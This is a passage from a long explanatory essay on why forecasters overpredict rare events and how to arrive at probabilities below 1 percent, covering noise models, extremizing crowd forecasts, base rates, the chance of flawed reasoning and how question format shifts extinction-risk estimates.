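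Both analysts could have perfectly calibrated records, because 3.6 percent is the right forecast for a person who knows only that much. The error is to treat the average of their forecasts as a summary of everything they know between them. Extremizing is meant to correct for this by moving the average closer to 0 or 100 percent. It can be reasonable for a crowd even when the same adjustment would be wrong for each member's own forecast.

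Cautious people can overpredict a rare event if they move their estimate toward the wrong number. Someone who knows little about the chance of a coup in a stable country should stay near the base rate for such countries, which may be well under 1 percent. If they move toward 50 percent instead, their forecast will be far too high. Peker and Wilkening (2022) make a related point about crowds in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*. When people share a starting belief other than 50 percent, caution keeps them near that belief, which may be wrong.

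Using medians doesn't remove this kind of caution, but it would remove an end-of-scale effect, so medians help tell the two apart. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) reports Baron and colleagues' finding that medians of the Good Judgment forecasts needed less correction than averages. They still needed some, which they wouldn't have if slips at the end of the scale were the only cause. Baron and colleagues also found that experts' forecasts needed less correction than other people's. This fits with caution, since people who already know most of what there is to know have less reason to hold back.

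The evidence to look for is therefore a group of forecasters who are each well calibrated but whose median forecast is too moderate, especially when they hold different information. The difference in calibration between the median and the individuals should shrink after they share what they know.

### Imagining the routes one at a time

A government can fall to a coup, a revolt, a lost election or a foreign invasion. When people judge the probability of each route separately, the total tends to exceed the probability they give to the government falling at all. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. In their theory, the probability a person states is the support they find for one description divided by the combined support for that description and its alternative. Listing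 the routes increases support for the government falling because it draws attention to possibilities that the short description leaves in the background.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, get the same result from random error. In their model, a person estimates a probability by counting remembered cases, but misreads each case with some small probability d. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is

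P + d − 2dP.

When d is 5 percent, an event that happened in 1 percent of cases gets an average estimate of 5.9 percent. This is because, as in Hugo's record, many cases without the event can be misread as cases with it, and only a few can be misread the other way.

Each route adds its own error. If four routes each have a 1 percent chance and only one of them can happen, the total chance is 4 percent.

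| What the person judges | True chance | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One route | 1% | 5.9% |
| The whole event, judged directly | 4% | 8.6% |
| The four routes, judged separately and added | 4% | 23.6% |

In general, n routes add up to (n−1)d more than the direct estimate, so the excess grows with every route on the list.

People's estimates for an event and for its opposite add up to 100 percent on average. In support theory this is an extra assumption, while in the noise model it follows from the formula because the errors cancel. Costello and Watts tested another such cancellation. For two events A and B, they added the estimates for A and for B, then subtracted the estimates for "A and B" and for "A or B". Probability theory requires a result of zero. In their data the average was very close to zero, even though the separate estimates were biased. This is good evidence that random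 error contributes to the effect, but it doesn't rule out that a vivid description also contributes.

The formula also implies that no event can get an average estimate below the error rate, d. If a skilled forecaster's estimates for near-impossible events average 1 percent, either their error rate is 1 percent or less, or they do something other than count remembered cases.

This cause is the easiest to test for, because the test doesn't require outcomes. The analyst only needs a person's forecasts for the whole event and for each route to it. The analyst can then check whether the route forecasts add up to more than the forecast for the whole, and whether the excess grows as more routes are listed. Outcomes are still needed to show which total is closer to the truth.

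### Questions that exist because of the news

People write forecasting questions about wars that look possible, and seldom about borders where nothing is happening. Suppose a question writer follows Hugo's 1,000 events, makes the same kind of error as Hugo, and writes questions only about the 180 that seem to have a 20 percent chance. Half of these really have a 1 percent chance and the other half a 20 percent chance, so on average 10.5 percent of the 180 events will happen.

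Forecasters who read the same alarming stories as the question writer and make the same mistakes will give all 180 events 20 percent, nearly twice the true frequency. Forecasters whose errors are independent of the writer's will give these events 10.5 percent on average, which is correct. The selection of questions therefore causes overprediction only if the forecasters were misled by whatever misled the writer, which seems likely when both rely on the same newspapers.

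Forecasters who ignored the news would also make errors. If they gave every question in the selected set the base rate across all 1,000 events, 2.9 percent, their forecasts would be much too low. An event in the news is often more likely than usual, but by less than the coverage suggests.

The evidence for this cause is indirect. Juslin and colleagues reviewed quiz studies and found that overconfidence differed between questions researchers had selected and questions that were representative of their subject. Critics had argued that representative questions only looked better because they were easier, but difficulty alone did not explain the difference. The choice of questions can therefore change how overconfident people seem, but quizzes about populations don't test whether headlines have this effect.

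The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament failed to beat a simple rule that always predicted no change. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. The result is consistent with a set of questions that leans toward alarming possibilities, but it could also occur with good forecasts of 5 percent on a small number of questions.

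An analyst could test for this cause by comparing questions that people wrote during a burst of news with questions produced by a fixed rule, such as one question per country every three months. If forecasters overpredict only on the first kind, the news is a likely cause. If they overpredict equally on both, it is probably not the main cause.

### Forecasts that stay put while time runs out

When an event has to happen by a deadline, each day that passes without it should lower the forecast. A reader's comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gives the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day for ten days. The chance of rolling at least one zero is 65 percent at the start. If no zero has appeared, it is 41 percent with five rolls left and 10 percent with one.

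The same arithmetic applies to small probabilities, such as the 5 percent chance that an event with a constant daily risk will happen within 100 days.

| Days left, with no event so far | Correct forecast |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 50 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.3% |

A person who enters 5 percent on the first day and never updates it is right at first but five times too high with 20 days left. If an analyst counts each forecast once for every day it stands, across many such questions, only about 2.6 percent of the 5 percent forecasts will be for events that happen. The forecaster was well calibrated on the first day, and the gap comes from the failure to update.

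Neglect is one reason. Another may be that people asked for a probability often judge a tendency instead, such as how aggressive a government is, as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Because a tendency has no deadline, someone who thinks a government is "quite aggressive" may give the same probability whether three months or three weeks remain.

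The same insensitivity to time that makes forecasts too high for a short window also makes them too low for a long one. Someone who judges only the tendency may treat a risk of 1 percent a year as 1 percent for a whole century, when the correct figure is 63 percent. Tetlock and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how people reason, building on earlier experiments in which people underestimated how much risk accumulates.

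Crowds seem to keep their forecasts fairly up to date. The Metaculus analysis tested whether a change in the community's forecast one day predicted the next day's change, using about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If people were generally slow to update, changes would tend to continue in the same direction, but on most questions they tended to reverse slightly. Questions with many forecasts showed a weak tendency to continue, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, which disappeared over two days. This is some evidence against slow updating, but a forecast that nobody lowers has no daily changes to correlate, so the test could miss the worst cases.

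Good forecasters can also overcorrect. Satopää and colleagues found that in the last ten days or so before the outcome, superforecasters' average forecast fell below the actual frequency of change, while ordinary trained teams' average did not. They suspect that some superforecasters entered 0 with a week still to go because they wanted to finish first. Five days before the outcome, 1 percent of the events to which superforecasters gave an average probability below 5 percent still happened. The comparison included at most 140 questions, so that is about one event, and the evidence for overconfidence comes mainly from the fall in the average.

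Sorting forecasts by the time left until the deadline separates these errors from the others. When forecasters fail to update, their early forecasts are about right and their late ones are too high, with the largest errors among forecasts that nobody has updated for weeks. If the late forecasts are too low, the forecaster has probably rounded a remaining risk down to zero.

### Giving a small chance too much weight

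All these causes affect the number a person states, but people can also state the right number and then act as if it were larger. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this in 1979 in prospect theory, their account of how people choose between gambles. Most people in their experiments preferred a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 to receiving 5 for certain. Most also preferred losing 5 for certain to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The average result is the same for both options in each choice, so people were giving the small chance more weight than its probability justified.

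The experimenters told participants the probabilities, so the participants did not have to estimate them. Kahneman and Tversky used the term "decision weight" for how much a probability counts in a choice. They estimated in 1992 that, for gains, a 1 percent chance gets a weight of about 5.5 percent and a 5 percent chance gets a weight of about 13 percent. A person can therefore know that a lottery ticket has a 1 percent chance of winning and still pay for it as though the chance were about 5 percent.

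Writers on forecasting often fail to distinguish overestimating a rare event's probability from overweighting the event, which means giving it more weight in a decision than its probability. Han and Budescu, for example, say in a single sentence that people do both. The distinction matters because better evidence or feedback may correct a mistaken forecast, but it won't change the mind of someone who knows the odds and enjoys the gamble. Overweighting also isn't always a mistake. Nassim Taleb objects that this literature grades yes-or-no forecasts when what matters to people is how much they could lose.

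To detect overweighting, an analyst needs both a person's forecasts and their choices. If events that someone gives a 1 percent chance happen 1 percent of the time, but the same person regularly pays 5 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if such an event happens, their forecasts are accurate but they overweight the small probability when they buy. Market prices alone can't reveal this, because they reflect traders' choices but don't record their forecasts.

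The pattern often reverses when people aren't told the odds. In a line of experiments that Ralph Hertwig and colleagues made well known in 2004, people learned about two gambles by trying them repeatedly. They then tended to choose as if rare outcomes had less weight than their probability warranted. Psychologists call the difference between this result and Kahneman and Tversky's the description–experience gap.

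Part of the explanation is that small samples usually contain too few rare events. Someone who tries a gamble 20 times has a 36 percent chance of never seeing an outcome that has a 5 percent probability. After 50 years, 61 percent of people will never have seen an event with a 1 percent chance each year, so their own experience suggests a probability of zero. The others will have seen it in at least 2 percent of their years, which keeps the average across everyone at 1 percent.

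Forecasters who rely on memory may give too little probability to kinds of events they have never experienced, and too much once they have experienced one. Their forecasts would be very low during quiet years, then jump after the first event to well above what a longer history would justify.

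## Deciding when to say 1 percent or less

Suppose Ines forecasts a 5 percent chance that her country's prime minister will leave office within the next three months, when no election is due, and suspects this is too high. Before looking at the news again, she should ask how often prime ministers there leave between elections. If it happens about once in ten years, with no pattern to the timing, the chance of at least one departure in t years is 1 − e^(−t/10). For three months, that is about 2.5 percent, half her forecast.

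### The rate and the time left

The same formula gives a starting point for other rates and periods.

| How often the event happens | 1 year left | 3 months left | 1 month left | 1 week left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 2 years | 39% | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| Once in 10 years | 9.5% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Once in 50 years | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

For an event that happens about once in ten years, 1 percent is an ordinary forecast when a month remains. When a year remains, the same forecast requires good evidence that the event is much less likely than usual that year. The formula also assumes that the risk is the same every day. If parliament will hold a confidence vote in the last week of the period, most of the risk falls in that week, and quiet weeks beforehand should hardly lower the forecast.

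The rate itself may be very uncertain. If "once in ten years" comes from three departures in thirty years, the 95 percent interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the three-month chance could be anywhere from 0.5 to 7 percent. Ines can't tell from one country's history whether to say 1 or 5 percent.

She can do better by looking at several groups of similar cases. Perhaps prime ministers in neighbouring countries leave early once in six years, and those in the first year of a term once in twenty. These rates give 4.1 and 1.2 percent for three months, and the average of all three figures is 2.6 percent. According to Mellers and colleagues, the Good Judgment Project trained its volunteers to consider several reference classes before anything specific to the event, and to average their estimates when they had more than one. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing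 expert political judgment* that the training, which took less than an hour, improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent. That result is for the whole training module across all probabilities, so it doesn't show how much the base-rate advice helps near zero.

### What has changed, and what counts as "yes"

Ines can now adjust her estimate for recent news, or for a lack of it. Suppose that trouble, such as a party revolt, was already visible three months before 60 percent of past departures, and that 10 percent of uneventful periods look just as troubled. She sees no trouble, which is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, times as likely if a departure is coming as if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by 0.44 lowers her estimate from 2.5 percent to 1.1 percent.

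The calm in parliament doesn't change the prime minister's risk of dying, though. If life tables give someone of that age a 3 percent chance of dying within a year, the chance for three months is 0.8 percent. Death therefore accounts for most of the remaining 1.1 percent, and reading more political news can't lower Ines's forecast much below 1 percent. She could easily have missed this if she had thought only about party politics.

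Listing the routes to "yes" guards against such omissions. In 2012 the project's forecasters had to say whether French or Swiss investigators would find elevated levels of polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. According to the blog Commoncog's summary of Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, the superforecaster Bill Flack listed three routes. Israel could have poisoned Arafat, his Palestinian enemies could have done so, or someone could have contaminated the body later to make it look like a poisoning. Flack then asked what each route would require. Many people would have answered a different question, whether Israel killed Arafat, and a person who thought that very unlikely might have given far too low a probability.

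A list of routes can also push a forecast too high, because people's estimates for the separate routes tend to add up to more than their estimate for the whole. Ines should use her list to find routes she has forgotten and then compare the total with the base rate. If the routes add up to 6 percent and the base rate is 2.5 percent, she needs to either point to something unusual about the present that justifies the higher total or lower her estimates for the routes.

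A question's wording can allow it to resolve "yes" through events that have little to do with what its writer had in mind. In the Arafat case, a positive result from either laboratory was enough for a "yes". If each laboratory had a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, independently of the other, the chance of a "yes" would be about 4 percent even with no polonium in the body. Most people who read about a lethal confrontation involving government forces would not picture something like the stabbing that settled the 2011 question about the South and East China Seas.

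Ines should therefore check the question's exact rules. They might count a deputy who takes over for a day while the prime minister has an operation, or the person judging the outcome might rely on a mistaken news report. If she puts the chance of such an accidental "yes" at 1 in 200, her forecast rises from 1.1 to 1.6 percent. An adviser preparing for a change of government would want the 1.1 percent figure, because an accidental "yes" brings no new government. As the real risk shrinks, accidents make up a larger share of "yes" outcomes. With a real risk of 0.1 percent and the same chance of an accident, they would make up five out of six.

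### When skilled forecasters go low

Barbara Mellers tested how well forecasters adjust for the time an event has to happen by asking whether Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would fall. Regular forecasters gave a 40 percent chance that it would fall within three months and 41 percent within six. Superforecasters said 15 and 24 percent. If the risk is steady, 15 percent over three months implies 28 percent over six, so the superforecasters adjusted slightly too little, while the regular forecasters barely adjusted. Someone who doesn't lower a forecast for a shorter window has no sound way of arriving at 1 percent.

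Skilled forecasters also seem to reach the extremes gradually. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, note that highly attentive forecasters move toward 0 or 100 percent as uncertainty falls. Because later forecasts partly reflect diligence, they measure boldness using only each person's first forecast on a question. Mellers and colleagues found that frequent updating predicted accuracy better than any other single behaviour they studied. By contrast, volunteers made the tournament's worst extreme forecasts early in the period when a question was open.

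The blog Slate Star Codex, in its review of *Superforecasting*, reports that superforecasters are less likely to think of things as 100 percent certain. Commoncog quotes one who was forecasting in 2014 whether Saudi Arabia would support cuts in oil production. The country had large reserves and could tolerate low prices, but it needed money for social spending, and the Saudis might think cuts were futile. The forecaster concluded, "Feels no-ish, 80%." The Saudis did not support cuts. A more confident "no" would have scored better, but the need for money was a clear reason to support cuts, and a forecast of 99 percent would have given it almost no weight.

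Superforecasters do enter very low probabilities when time is nearly up, and their forecasts in the last ten days before an outcome suggest that they sometimes go too low. Moving from 1 percent to 0 can improve the Brier score on a question by at most 0.0001, but if the event happens, a forecast of 0 gets the worst possible score.

### Extremizing a crowd's forecast

Ines works alone. An analyst who has forecasts from fifty people may have another reason to go below 5 percent, because each of those people may know something the others don't. Extremizing is a way to allow for this. The usual formula is the linear log-odds transformation, which Han and Budescu set out as

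log(p′/(1−p′)) = γ log(p/(1−p)) + τ,

where p is the crowd's forecast and p′ the adjusted one. The number τ corrects a general lean toward "yes" or "no", and analysts often set it to zero. The formula then simply raises the odds to the power γ. An exponent above 1 moves the forecast away from 50 percent, and an exponent below 1 moves it back.

| Crowd's forecast | γ = 1.2 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
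| 45% | 44% | 43% | 40% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

An exponent of 1.5 barely changes a forecast of 45 percent, but it divides a 5 percent forecast by four and a 1 percent forecast by ten. The value is realistic, since Atanasov and Himmelstein used it to pool Good Judgment forecasts, though they did not tune it for accuracy.

Averaging forecasts can understate a crowd's combined evidence, which is the reason for moving the average further from the base rate. Suppose n people start from the same base rate and each learns a different, independent piece of evidence. Each person's log odds are then the base rate's log odds plus a term for that evidence. Someone who knew everything would add all n terms, but averaging the log odds adds only the average term, so the average moves 1/n of the proper distance from the base rate. Multiplying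 that distance by n corrects this. If everyone has the same evidence, the average is already right and the multiplier should be 1. Real crowds fall between these cases, so analysts estimate the multiplier from past questions.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, derive a pooling rule with one adjustable number from a model of how experts estimate probabilities. They tested it on forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. The Good Judgment Project's winning method used a similar rule. It averaged log odds, applied a fitted exponent, and gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had good records or put in more effort. Mellers and colleagues report that this method beat a simple average of a control group's forecasts by as much as 60 percent. Because the method combined several adjustments, that figure doesn't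 measure how much extremizing alone contributed.

#### Away from 50 percent, or away from the base rate?

The argument about evidence supports moving a forecast away from the base rate, but the usual formula moves it away from 50 percent. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* says extremizing is more precisely described as moving a forecast away from a prior probability, and Satopää and Ungar (2015) recommend shifting averages away from the overall mean. The two methods may agree in the middle of the scale but can differ greatly for rare events.

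The two analysts in the previous section started from a base rate of 10 percent and both said 3.6 percent, when the right pooled answer was 1.2 percent. Doubling their distance from the base rate, measured in log odds, gives 1.2 percent. Raising their odds to the power of 1.5, which pushes the forecast away from 50 percent, gives 0.7 percent. That is too low because this method also exaggerates the base rate, which both analysts had already counted in full.

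The standard formula, which moves forecasts away from 50 percent, can even move them in the wrong direction. Suppose an event has a base rate of 2 percent, and bad news has led the crowd to forecast 4 percent. The pooled evidence suggests a number above 4. With an exponent of 1.5, moving away from the base rate gives 5.6 percent. Moving away from 50 percent gives 0.8 percent, which is below the base rate even though the evidence suggests a higher risk.

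When nobody knows the shared starting point, Peker and Wilkening propose estimating it by also asking people to guess the average of everyone else's forecasts. They fit a line relating the guesses to the forecasts and find the point where the two are equal, which in their model is the belief everyone started from. The method improved calibration on 910 tasks about science, state capitals, art prices and American football, but these were mostly quiz-like questions, so its value for rare events is unproven. For many forecasting questions, a historical base rate is a simpler way to estimate the starting point.

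#### When to leave the crowd's number alone

If a thousand people read the same article and all say 5 percent, they have no separate information to combine. Moving their forecast to 1.2 percent would divide the odds by 4.4 without any new evidence to justify it. Forecasters who have argued in a team, or who can see one another's numbers, are closer to this case than strangers working separately.

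Forecasts from some crowds, especially crowds of experts, need little further adjustment. Han and Budescu mention cases in which the best exponent was below 1. If a well-calibrated group of superforecasters says 1 percent, an exponent of 1.5 would make its forecast ten times too low.

The averaging method also affects the result. If three people say 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, their average probability is 3.7 percent. Averaging their log odds gives 1.0 percent, which an exponent of 1.5 then lowers to 0.1 percent. Baron and colleagues suggest that averaging log odds already avoids the distortion that random error causes near the ends of the scale, so an exponent fitted to ordinary averages may be too strong for log-odds averages. With log odds, a single forecast of zero would also make the combined probability zero, whatever the others said.

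The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* raises a different objection. Three experts assign probabilities to three outcomes, one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50 percent to a different outcome and 25 percent to each of the other two. Averaging log odds gives each outcome 32.5 percent, which adds up to less than 100 percent. An analyst can rescale the numbers, but this is a good reason to be careful about averaging log odds on questions with many unlikely answers.

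Without a set of resolved questions, the exponent is a guess. Han and Budescu illustrate the fitting with two professional forecasters who predicted the same year's euro-area inflation. An exponent of 0.62 would have improved the first forecast most, and an exponent of 3.91 the second. On a yes-or-no question, those exponents would turn 5 percent into 14 percent and 0.001 percent, respectively. One outcome can't show which exponent is better for the next question. Even a large set may be a poor guide to extreme probabilities if most of its forecasts lie between 10 and 90 percent, because the fit then depends mainly on how well the crowd forecasts in that range.

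An analyst with only a handful of outcomes should probably report the median unchanged. An analyst with a few hundred can fit the exponent on half of them and use the other half to check that it improves the logarithmic score for the lowest forecasts as well as overall.

### How low an argument can take a forecast

Suppose Ines finds a constitutional rule that seems to make it almost impossible to remove a prime minister before spring. May she now say 0.01 percent? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a number is only the probability of the event if the reasoning behind it is sound. The full probability is

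P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if flawed) × P(flawed).

If a forecaster estimates a risk at 0.01 percent, but there is a 5 percent chance that the reasoning is flawed and the risk is really 10 percent, the total is 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or about 0.5 percent. Nearly all of that comes from the chance that the reasoning is flawed, so lowering the original estimate from 0.01 percent to one in a billion would barely change the total.

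| Chance the reasoning is flawed | Total if the risk would then be 1% | Total if it would be 5% | Total if it would be 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 0.06% | 0.26% | 0.51% |
| 20% | 0.21% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

A forecaster can often estimate the risk of an event if their reasoning is flawed by using the probability they would have given without that reasoning. If they start at 5 percent and then find an argument that seems to rule the event out, they should go below 1 percent only if they are more than 80 percent sure that the argument holds, and below 0.1 percent only if they are more than 98 percent sure.

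Ord and colleagues collected rough indications of how often careful reasoning fails. One study estimated that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. None of these is a failure rate for forecasts, and many of the errors won't have changed a conclusion. But an evening's reasoning about politics that nobody else has checked is unlikely to be more reliable than a published paper, so a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw seems a modest estimate.

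A forecaster can also get the arithmetic right but have the wrong picture of the world. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the theory but had left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7. A forecaster would make a similar mistake by studying every way parliament can remove a prime minister but overlooking the possibility that the prime minister resigns.

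Ord and colleagues took their main example from particle accelerators. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York state, physicists calculated that the chance of it creating a kind of matter that could consume the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva. A figure that small gives almost no information about the overall risk, which depends on whether the physics is right.

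The risk if the reasoning fails is the hard part to estimate. Ord and colleagues thought that few people would claim to know it for the Large Hadron Collider. A flaw in the safety case for an earlier collider in New York shows why a high guess would also be a mistake. That case relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only ever observe a planet that had survived, which weakens that evidence. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original bound.

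Doubt about the argument behind a forecast of one in a billion should usually raise the forecast, because there is almost no room below it and nearly any alternative estimate would be higher. For the same reason, doubt should usually lower a forecast of 99.99 percent. With a forecast of 30 percent, doubt could just as well mean that the risk is lower than stated.

A second argument helps if it would still hold if the first failed. If two independent arguments each have a 5 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25 percent, and the total in the first example drops from 0.5 percent to about 0.035 percent. The Large Hadron Collider's safety report used this approach for black holes. It argued that any black holes would decay, that even stable ones would probably keep an electric charge that made them harmless, and that if both claims were wrong, old stars would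 already show the damage. Ines would gain much less from two commentators who had both read the same constitutional lawyer.

But some tiny probabilities are completely justified. Ord and colleagues accept this, and credit Eliezer Yudkowsky with the remark that nobody could run a lottery without predicting chances below one in a million. A ticket that must match six numbers out of 49 wins the jackpot with a probability of 1 in 13,983,816. The designers know the mechanism, and they sell enough tickets for each draw to check the odds regularly against the number of winners. Even a flaw in their reasoning would rarely affect a particular ticket's chances. If someone has rigged the draw, a ticket bought at random is still no more likely than any other to be the winner they chose.

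Long records can support small probabilities in the same way. Mellers and colleagues give an American's annual risk of dying in a flood as 1 in 8 million. In a country of over 300 million people, that is around 40 deaths a year, enough to estimate the rate fairly well even though each person's risk is tiny. A forecaster who gives a coup a 0.01 percent chance has no comparable count unless someone has recorded tens of thousands of cases in which that kind of coup could have happened.

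## Asking for small probabilities without shaping the answer

Changing the form of a question can change the small probabilities people give by a factor of several hundred thousand, at least when they have little practice with such numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute found this when it tested whether showing people the known probabilities of rare events would change their forecasts. Alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, it surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability was 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director recalls wondering whether they had learned anything from the tournament that they couldn't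 have learned from random people on the internet.

The institute then gave the same sample a different questionnaire, which listed ten events with known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. Respondents then had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Event by 2100 | Median percentage | Median "1 in X", after ten examples | Fall |
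|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 5 percent thinks it is 15,000 times as likely as dying from lightning, while someone who puts it at 1 in 15 million thinks it is less likely than a given newborn becoming president. The examples contain no information about pandemics, weapons or AI that could justify moving from one view to the other.

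### Two changes at once

The second questionnaire changed the answer format and added examples, so its results can't show which change affected the estimates. Separating their effects would take four groups, and the institute has answers from only two.

| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | not asked |
| "1 in X" | not asked | 1 in 15 million |

If the format caused the fall, people probably treat 1 percent as about the lowest percentage anyone gives, and "1 in X" removes that floor. If the examples caused it, people probably chose numbers near the ones they had just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Each change may also strengthen the other, since 1 in 300,000 is easier to take in than 0.0003 percent. Randomly assigning each person to one of four versions, with either format and with or without examples, would separate these effects. It would also remove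 a third difference between the questionnaires. People saw the second after answering the first, so some may have taken its list of rare events as a hint that their earlier answers were too high.

A follow-up suggests that the examples mattered. The institute removed the rarest events from the list, and Karger reports that several people chose the lowest probability still on it. He thinks they may be badly miscalibrated, or may only mean that the risk is very low. In the second case, 1 in 30 million is not really an estimate, and the earlier 2 percent may not have been one either.

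Karger illustrates this with an interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. As he retells it, Khan said she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction. When the journalist asked whether that meant there was no chance, she answered, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%."

The relative size of the two risks hardly changed. AI accounted for 40 percent of the extinction risk in the first pair of medians and 50 percent in the second. This suggests that people may have a steadier view of which risks are larger than of how large each one is, although a ratio of medians isn't any one person's opinion.

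### Would skilled forecasters move as far?

The shift might be smaller among the tournament's participants. Many of the experts had a considered view on extinction before anyone asked them for a number. Superforecasters are practiced at converting percentages to odds, and their median of 0.38 percent for extinction caused by AI shows that they are willing to go below 1 percent. But a smaller shift could still be very large. If superforecasters' estimates fell by a factor of 1,000 instead of 750,000, their 1 percent for extinction from any cause would become 1 in 100,000.

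Experts show this kind of effect too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, asked about future milestones in two ways. One version asked for the year by which the chance of a milestone would reach 10, 50 or 90 percent, and the other asked for the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. A consistent person would describe the same probability curve either way, but the wording affected the answers to every prediction question. The survey's designers averaged the two versions. The questions covered the whole range of probabilities, so they don't show how much wording would shift experts' answers near zero.

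The direct test would be to give superforecasters and experts the ten examples and the "1 in X" box. Karger said the institute had not done this as of September 2024. He also described a larger experiment on low and mid-range probabilities, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov. Among the first few hundred participants, some ways of asking produced more accurate small probabilities than others, but Karger didn't know whether this difference would persist. More than two years later, no final results appear to be public, so nobody can say how much of the tournament's 1 percent and 6 percent estimates comes from the format.

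### Percentages or "1 in X"

Asking people about a rare event may raise their estimate of its probability. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warns that people tend to ignore very unlikely events until a question draws attention to them, and then give them too much weight. The paper cites prospect theory, which is about choices between gambles and so is only indirect evidence about probability estimates.

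Asking for percentages probably also pushes small estimates upward. Percentages below 1 require decimals, which few people use without prompting, and three-quarters of the Good Judgment forecasts were multiples of five. Percentages are still the usual format. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives its AI models' and expert panel's estimates of AI catastrophe as percentages.

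*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies, such as 3 in 10,000, may be more useful than percentages below 1 percent. This advice is about presenting risks to readers, who have an easier task than people who must come up with a number. The same paper warns against comparing risks in the "1 in X" form, because some readers think 1 in 700 is likelier than 1 in 500. A respondent who makes that mistake will lower a probability when they mean to raise it. Asking for "X in 1 million" avoids the confusion, though mentioning a million may suggest a tiny answer.

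The public survey suggests that asking for answers as "1 in X" lowers them. High probabilities are awkward to enter in this format, since 1 in 2 is already 50 percent and someone who believes 80 percent has to enter 1 in 1.25. Respondents can reasonably infer that the researcher expects a low probability.

Researchers also have to be careful when they combine "1 in X" answers. If three people say 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 million, averaging the probabilities gives about 1 in 30, but averaging the Xs gives about 1 in 334,000. The median is 1 in 1,000 either way.

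Weather research suggests that format alone may not matter much. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes experiments by Joslyn and colleagues in which the choice between frequencies and probabilities made little difference. Whether the presentation suited the decision people had to make mattered much more. If this carries over to extinction, the examples probably caused most of the fall. But the people in those experiments were using a forecast they had been given, and it is easier to be consistent when using a number than when estimating one.

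A questionnaire can reduce the influence of either format by showing each answer in the other format as soon as it is entered. Someone who types 0.5 percent could see "1 in 200, or 5 in 1,000" beside the box and decide whether that is what they meant.

### Choosing the order of magnitude first

Stan Pinsent proposed another method in a comment on the institute's research plan, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023). Respondents would first choose a range for the risk, such as 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down, without needing to know anything about lightning.

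*The Improbability Scale* expresses a probability p as −log₁₀(p), so each additional point means a probability ten times smaller. On this scale, 5 percent is 1.3, 1 percent is 2.0, being dealt a royal flush in five cards is 5.8, and winning the Powerball jackpot is 8.1. The public's median estimate for extinction moved from 1.3 to 7.2.

Neither proposal comes with evidence that it makes people more accurate. The choice of bands could also shape the answers, because people who have no idea may pick a band near the middle. The middle is 1 in 1,000 if the bands run from certainty to 1 in 1 million, but about 1 in 30,000 if they run to 1 in 1 billion. The first step also doesn't help people tell 1 percent from 5 percent, since both fit in the band from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100.

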